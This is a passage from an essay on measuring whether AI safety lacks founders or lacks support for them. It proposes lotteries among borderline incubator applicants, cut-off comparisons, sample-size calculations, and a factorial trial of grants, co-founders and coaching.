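An incubator could publish how many applicants met its standard and how many places it had. If 40 met the standard and there were 20 places, the incubator was short of places. If 12 met it and eight places stayed empty, the incubator was short of good applicants. It would have to set the standard before reading the applications, or interviewers might adjust it to match the number of places. Interviewers could also re-score some applications from earlier years without knowing the dates, to check whether the standard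 had changed. This check could have informed Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka's argument about whether MATS participants had got worse.

Programmes would need to record why each place went unfilled. The applicants may have been weak, the best of them may have taken jobs at AI companies, or the staff may have had no time to advise anyone else. Only the first reason clearly supports the view that AI safety lacks founders and leaders.

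Boards could publish when they advertised each leadership job, when someone started, the salary, and how many candidates they would have been content to hire. If a researcher took over because the board found nobody else, the board should record the job as still open. Otherwise the job would appear filled, though the organisation still lacks the director it wanted.

Programmes know least about the people they reject. They could email rejected applicants one and two years after the decision to ask whether they have founded something, what job they have and what help they found elsewhere. Many application forms in the field already include a request for permission to share details with other employers, so programmes could add one for permission to follow up. People whose plans failed may be less likely to reply, so staff would have to look up those who don't.

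If many rejected applicants had founded good organisations, the programme would know that it was turning away capable people. If almost none had, the programme might have chosen well, or the people it rejected might have needed its help. To find out which, it would have to compare similar people, only some of whom got help.

### A lottery among borderline applicants

Suppose an incubator has 200 applicants and 20 places. Its staff first reject every project that looks dangerous, then score the rest. They admit the ten applicants with the highest scores and draw lots among the next 20 for the other ten places. Two years later they compare the lottery's winners with its losers. Because chance decides which of those 20 get help, as it did in Nigeria's business plan competition, with enough cohorts any lasting difference between the groups must come from the programme. Winners who turn their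 places down still count as winners, because they may have the best alternatives.

Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) describes its use in a study of student aid in Nebraska. The top-ranked students received aid, the bottom group did not, and a lottery decided who in the middle received it.

A lottery would turn away some people whom programme directors would have chosen, but the directors' rankings near the line are probably not very reliable. At MATS, scores on a coding test were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings, and the staff of programmes with thousands of applicants can spend only a little time on each. A smaller lottery also reduces the loss. In Owen and Varian's model, where half the applicants get help and the strongest gain most from it, the total benefit lost rises with the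 square of the share who draw lots, so a lottery for the middle half loses a quarter as much as a lottery for everyone.

If 30 per cent of winners and 10 per cent of losers found a useful organisation, the programme's help is turning people into founders, which is evidence of a shortage of support. If 10 per cent of each group do, either few borderline applicants could lead an organisation or the programme's help is poor. If 40 per cent of each group do, these applicants manage without the programme, and neither shortage is stopping them. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the ten strongest might benefit more if Assenova and Chang are right that capable founders use help best.

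### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, which they call the test's power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of people each group needs. With those two choices it becomes:

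n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the founding rates without and with help, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, the numerator is (1.109 + 0.460)², or about 2.46. Dividing by 0.2² gives 62 people per group. A medical example in *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* with the same two percentages also gives 62.

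| Rate without help | Rate with help | People per group | Cohorts needed, with ten lottery winners in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 54% | 91% | 22 | 3 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 | 7 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 20 |

The rates of 54 and 91 per cent come from McKenzie's study of would-be founders in Nigeria. If support made as much difference in AI safety, two incubators could detect it in two cohorts each. An effect that large seems unlikely, because AI safety founders have more potential sources of funding, but a small lottery could at least rule it out. If the programme raised the founding rate by only ten percentage points, the incubators would need about 200 people per group to detect the effect, which would take years.

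Some people will stop answering emails. If a fifth do, a programme that wants answers from 62 people has to start with 78.

One cohort can't settle the question. Catalyze Impact's pilot produced 11 organisations. If six of them were doing useful work two years later, the true rate for such organisations could be anywhere from about 25 to 85 per cent. Even if places were assigned by lottery, a comparison of 11 winners with 11 losers would fail to detect a rise from 10 to 30 per cent about four times in five.

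Incubators would therefore have to pool their results. Each could run its own lottery and ask the same questions at the same intervals. Each would compare its winners only with its own losers, because different incubators may attract different applicants. A statistician could then combine the differences. Hickey and colleagues note that some statisticians accept trials that are too small on their own, provided the researchers report everything and avoid bias, because the results can be combined later. Pooling would also show whether one incubator does much better than the rest.

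### A comparison on either side of a cut-off

An incubator that won't choose applicants by lottery can still learn something by scoring every applicant, admitting everyone above a cutoff, and later comparing people just above it with people just below. Start-Up Chile's evaluators did this. Interviewers have to record their scores before anyone knows the cutoff, since otherwise they could raise the score of an applicant they like to get them in. The incubator then has to keep to the cutoff, which Start-Up Chile's officials did not always do.

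The main advantage of this test is that programmes could run it with old records. A programme that kept the scores from a 2023 cohort could look up both groups now.

A cut-off comparison needs many more people than a lottery. Applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway, so the researchers have to estimate that trend and the effect of help from the same data. Owen and Varian calculate that when half the applicants are admitted, a lottery for everyone is 2.75 to four times as efficient, depending on how the scores are spread. To match a lottery with 62 people in each group, a cut-off comparison would need roughly 340 to 500 applicants. Its estimate would also apply only to people at the cut-off.

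Allocating some places by lottery recovers part of the loss. A lottery among the middle half of applicants makes the comparison about 2.3 times as efficient as a plain cut-off. The gain is smaller for a selective programme. Owen and Varian considered a lottery in the second-highest tenth of the ranking, which is about where an incubator's borderline applicants would be. It cut the variance of their most important estimate, how the benefit changes with rank, to about 60 per cent of its variance under a cut-off.

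Other fields often run cut-off comparisons that are too small. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) covers 64 such analyses in political science, and only 22 per cent of them had 80 per cent power to detect a small effect. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) cites a review in which the median study had about 1,000 people and the smallest had 185. The total sample size can also be misleading, because people far from the cut-off add little information.

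MATS is probably the only AI safety programme with enough applicants for this test, but it accepts so few that not many fall just above the admission cutoff. If mentors choose their own fellows, each mentor has a separate cutoff. MATS could combine several years of records, but it would have to find out what hundreds of rejected applicants did next.

### Money, a co-founder and coaching

A lottery for incubator places tests a whole package of help. To find out which part matters, a funder could recruit technical researchers who want to found something, check that their projects are safe and plausible, and assign them at random to four groups:

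| | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| **No co-founder supplied** | Money alone | Money and coaching |
| **Experienced operations co-founder supplied** | Money and co-founder | Money and both |

Every researcher would get the same budget, say $300,000 for a year, which is within the range of Project Tailwind's smallest grants. The co-founder's salary and the coach's fee would come out of that budget. Otherwise the groups with more help would also have more money, and nobody could tell which had made the difference. Researchers in the money-alone group could spend their budget as they liked, including on an operations manager they found themselves, so the trial would test whether finding a good partner, rather than paying one, is an obstacle.

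The coaching should be regular and come from someone who has run a similar organisation, as in the Chilean school. Researchers who dislike their co-founder should be able to ask for another once, because Ronak Mehta's experience suggests that poor partnerships take up a lot of time. After two years, independent judges would decide which projects had become useful organisations. Counting how many people had registered an organisation would show little, since all of them would have had the money to do it.

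A fifth group would be experienced leaders from outside AI safety, such as people who have run a hospital department or built a company. They would receive the same budget and coaching, with a technical researcher as co-founder. If Marius Hobbhahn is right about how readily researchers join other people's organisations, these researchers may be easier to find than founders. Nobody can assign people at random to be researchers or managers, so the comparison with the other groups would be weaker, but a funder could still learn from it which kind of person used the package better.

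Recruiting for the trial would also test the supply of co-founders. With 62 researchers in each group, the organisers would need 124 experienced operations people, and employers in the field already find few qualified applicants for such posts. If the organisers couldn't find them after a wide search with good pay, that would be strong evidence that leaders are scarce.

### Choosing the question before the numbers

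With two kinds of help there are several effects to measure. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. For the co-founder they are:

effect without coaching = (money and co-founder) − (money alone)

effect with coaching = (money and both) − (money and coaching)

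average effect = half the sum of the two

interaction = half the difference between them, with coaching minus without

Medical researchers often use these trials to answer two questions at once. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase together. Its organisers assumed that each drug worked about equally well with or without the other, so every patient helped to measure both effects. If the same were true of co-founders and coaching, a funder could detect a rise from 10 to 30 per cent for each with about 124 people, 31 in each of the four groups.

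That assumption may not hold for founders. A coach's advice to hire may be useless to a researcher who has nobody to run the hiring, and an operations manager can't do much for a project with no direction. AFFINITIE, a programme of trials in the UK's National Health Service, had a similar problem when it tested better reports on how hospitals used blood transfusions and better support for the staff who received the reports. Because the reports might work only with the support, its designers allowed for an interaction between the two when they decided how many hospital trusts to include.

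Measuring a co-founder's effect separately with and without coaching takes twice as many people as measuring the average effect equally well, because each comparison uses only half of them. Suppose the true success rates were 30 per cent for researchers who got both a co-founder and coaching, and 10 per cent in the other three groups. Detecting that interaction would take about 95 people per group, or 380 in all. Adding 95 outside leaders would bring the total to 475 and the grants to about $143 million, a little less than Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution. The main difficulty is therefore the number of projects rather than money, since the trial would have to fund many times more projects than the number of organisations the field seems to found in a year.

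A smaller trial could compare money alone with money plus both kinds of help. It would need 124 researchers to detect the same rise, but if the help worked, funders wouldn't know whether they had to pay for both kinds.

### What the results would mean

Percentages of projects that become useful organisations within two years might follow one of these patterns.

| Money alone | Money and co-founder | Money and coaching | Money and both | Outside leaders with a technical partner | What it favours |
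|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Support shortage |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | Leadership shortage |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | Each kind of help works only with the other |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Money was enough |

If results looked like the top row, researchers could become good founders with help, and a co-founder would add about twice as much as coaching. But supplying a co-founder counts as support only if such people are available. If the organisers had to recruit all of them from other safety organisations, the same results would show how valuable experienced leaders are but give little evidence of how many more projects the field could run.

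If researchers did equally badly in every group while outside leaders did well, the field would lack leaders and could recruit them from elsewhere. If outside leaders did badly too, the result would fit Habryka's view that founders need a rare understanding of the problems. It could also mean that the judges set too high a standard or that the coaches were poor.

Average effects would be misleading if each kind of help worked only with the other. In that row, a co-founder adds 20 points with coaching and nothing without it, so the average effect is 10 points. A funder who saw only the average might pay for co-founders alone and gain nothing. Incubators that offer one kind of help and refer people elsewhere for the rest would be wasting much of their effort.

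If 40 per cent succeeded in every group, early money might have been the only thing missing, or these researchers might have succeeded without it. Comparing the four groups can't settle this, because all of them get money. A programme would have to run a separate lottery for grants and compare people who received one with people who didn't.

### Slow results and uncertain quality

Funders could get a first answer after nine months, when the shortest Project Tailwind grants end, instead of waiting two years. Useful signs would be that the founder has left their old job, hired someone, produced something that people outside the organisation use, or dropped an idea that wasn't working. Programmes could check whether these signs predicted later progress at organisations that started in 2023 and 2024. Money raised would be a less reliable sign.

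Quality is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving warns applicants that avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure", and that even a company's revenue won't necessarily match its effect on safety. Judges would have to read what each project produced without knowing which group it came from, and say whether they would pay for another year of it. They should also be able to mark a project as harmful, so that the growth of a dangerous project doesn't count as a success.

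The judges need to hold different views on strategy. Kidd and Habryka disagreed about the organisations that Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, and panels of their allies might reach opposite conclusions from the same trial, so the organisers should publish the individual scores as well as the average. Because the field is small, judges will recognise some projects, and the organisers can ask them to say when they do.

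### Help that reaches the wrong group

People who lose a lottery will look for help elsewhere. Constellation allows its residents to join other programmes, and *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, lists 11 sources of funding. They include BlueDot, which gives fast grants to new projects and individuals, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000.

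When losers find help elsewhere, the trial makes help look less useful than it is. If a programme raises the founding rate from 10 to 30 per cent, but three in ten losers find equally good help elsewhere, the losers' rate rises to 16 per cent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the trial needs about 140 people per group instead of 62. The gap also shrinks when winners don't take up the help they won. In a British-led trial of heart surgery that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4 per cent of patients in one group did not get the operation they were assigned.

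Organisers can't and shouldn't stop rejected applicants from finding another funder, but they can ask everyone in both groups what help they received and allow for it when deciding how many people to recruit. Coaches should work with only one group, and the two groups should sit apart, since people who share an office give one another advice. If most rejected applicants quickly found similar help, that would be evidence against the support-shortage view.

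### Persuading programmes to publish failures

An incubator that publishes a poor result may lose its next grant and look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Funders pay for nearly all of these programmes, so they can change this by making publication a condition of their grants. Before each cohort started, the programme would write down what it would measure and when. An outside researcher would hold the records and publish the pooled result, whether good or bad. Programmes could see their own figures first, and a funder could promise not to end a grant because of one weak cohort, since even a leading accelerator can have one.

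Applicants need protection too. Someone whose organisation failed may be looking for a job, and readers could easily identify them in a cohort of only 11 projects. Pooling several cohorts makes identification harder.

### What open calls can show without a trial

If founders hear about an open call with a large budget and good proposals still don't arrive, a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. Project Tailwind offers grants of almost any size and accepts ideas outside its own list, so grant size and subject should deter few capable founders.

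Coefficient Giving could record why it refused each serious proposal. If it often liked the idea but the applicant had no co-founder, the field would need better matching, whereas more support wouldn't help much if applicants had full teams but poor judgement. It could also ask successful applicants what they would have done without the grant and whether they had applied to a safety funder before. Many strong newcomers would suggest that capable people had needed an invitation to apply.

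An earlier search by the same funder shows why the reasons matter. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff looked for technical safety grants they were missing and were somewhat surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" ones they found. He also said that the team had too few grantmakers. A project is ready to start only when someone has a plan and a team, so the search would not have counted a researcher with a very good idea and no co-founder. The result may therefore reflect a shortage of founders or a shortage of the support that researchers need to become founders.

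Funders can learn more from repeated calls for proposals than from a single call. Zvi Mowshowitz saw worthy applications rise between 2021 and 2024, which suggests that the supply of good proposals can grow within three years. The field, its funding and public concern about AI also grew over that period, and any of them could have caused the rise. A funder could learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by offering to find co-founders in one round and keeping the other terms the same. If far more good proposals arrived, that would suggest a lack of co-founders had been limiting the supply, although news about AI between the rounds could also affect who applied.

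Counts from an open call are hard to interpret if nobody has time to read the proposals. Coefficient Giving may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. It would then have to say how many it left unread, or people might mistake a shortage of grantmakers for a shortage of founders. The counts also leave out people who never heard of the call or decided they had no chance.

Project Tailwind could provide the missing comparison for money as well. Coefficient Giving could choose by lottery among the small proposals it finds hardest to decide on. Sixty-two grants of $200,000 would cost $12.4 million, a little over 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.
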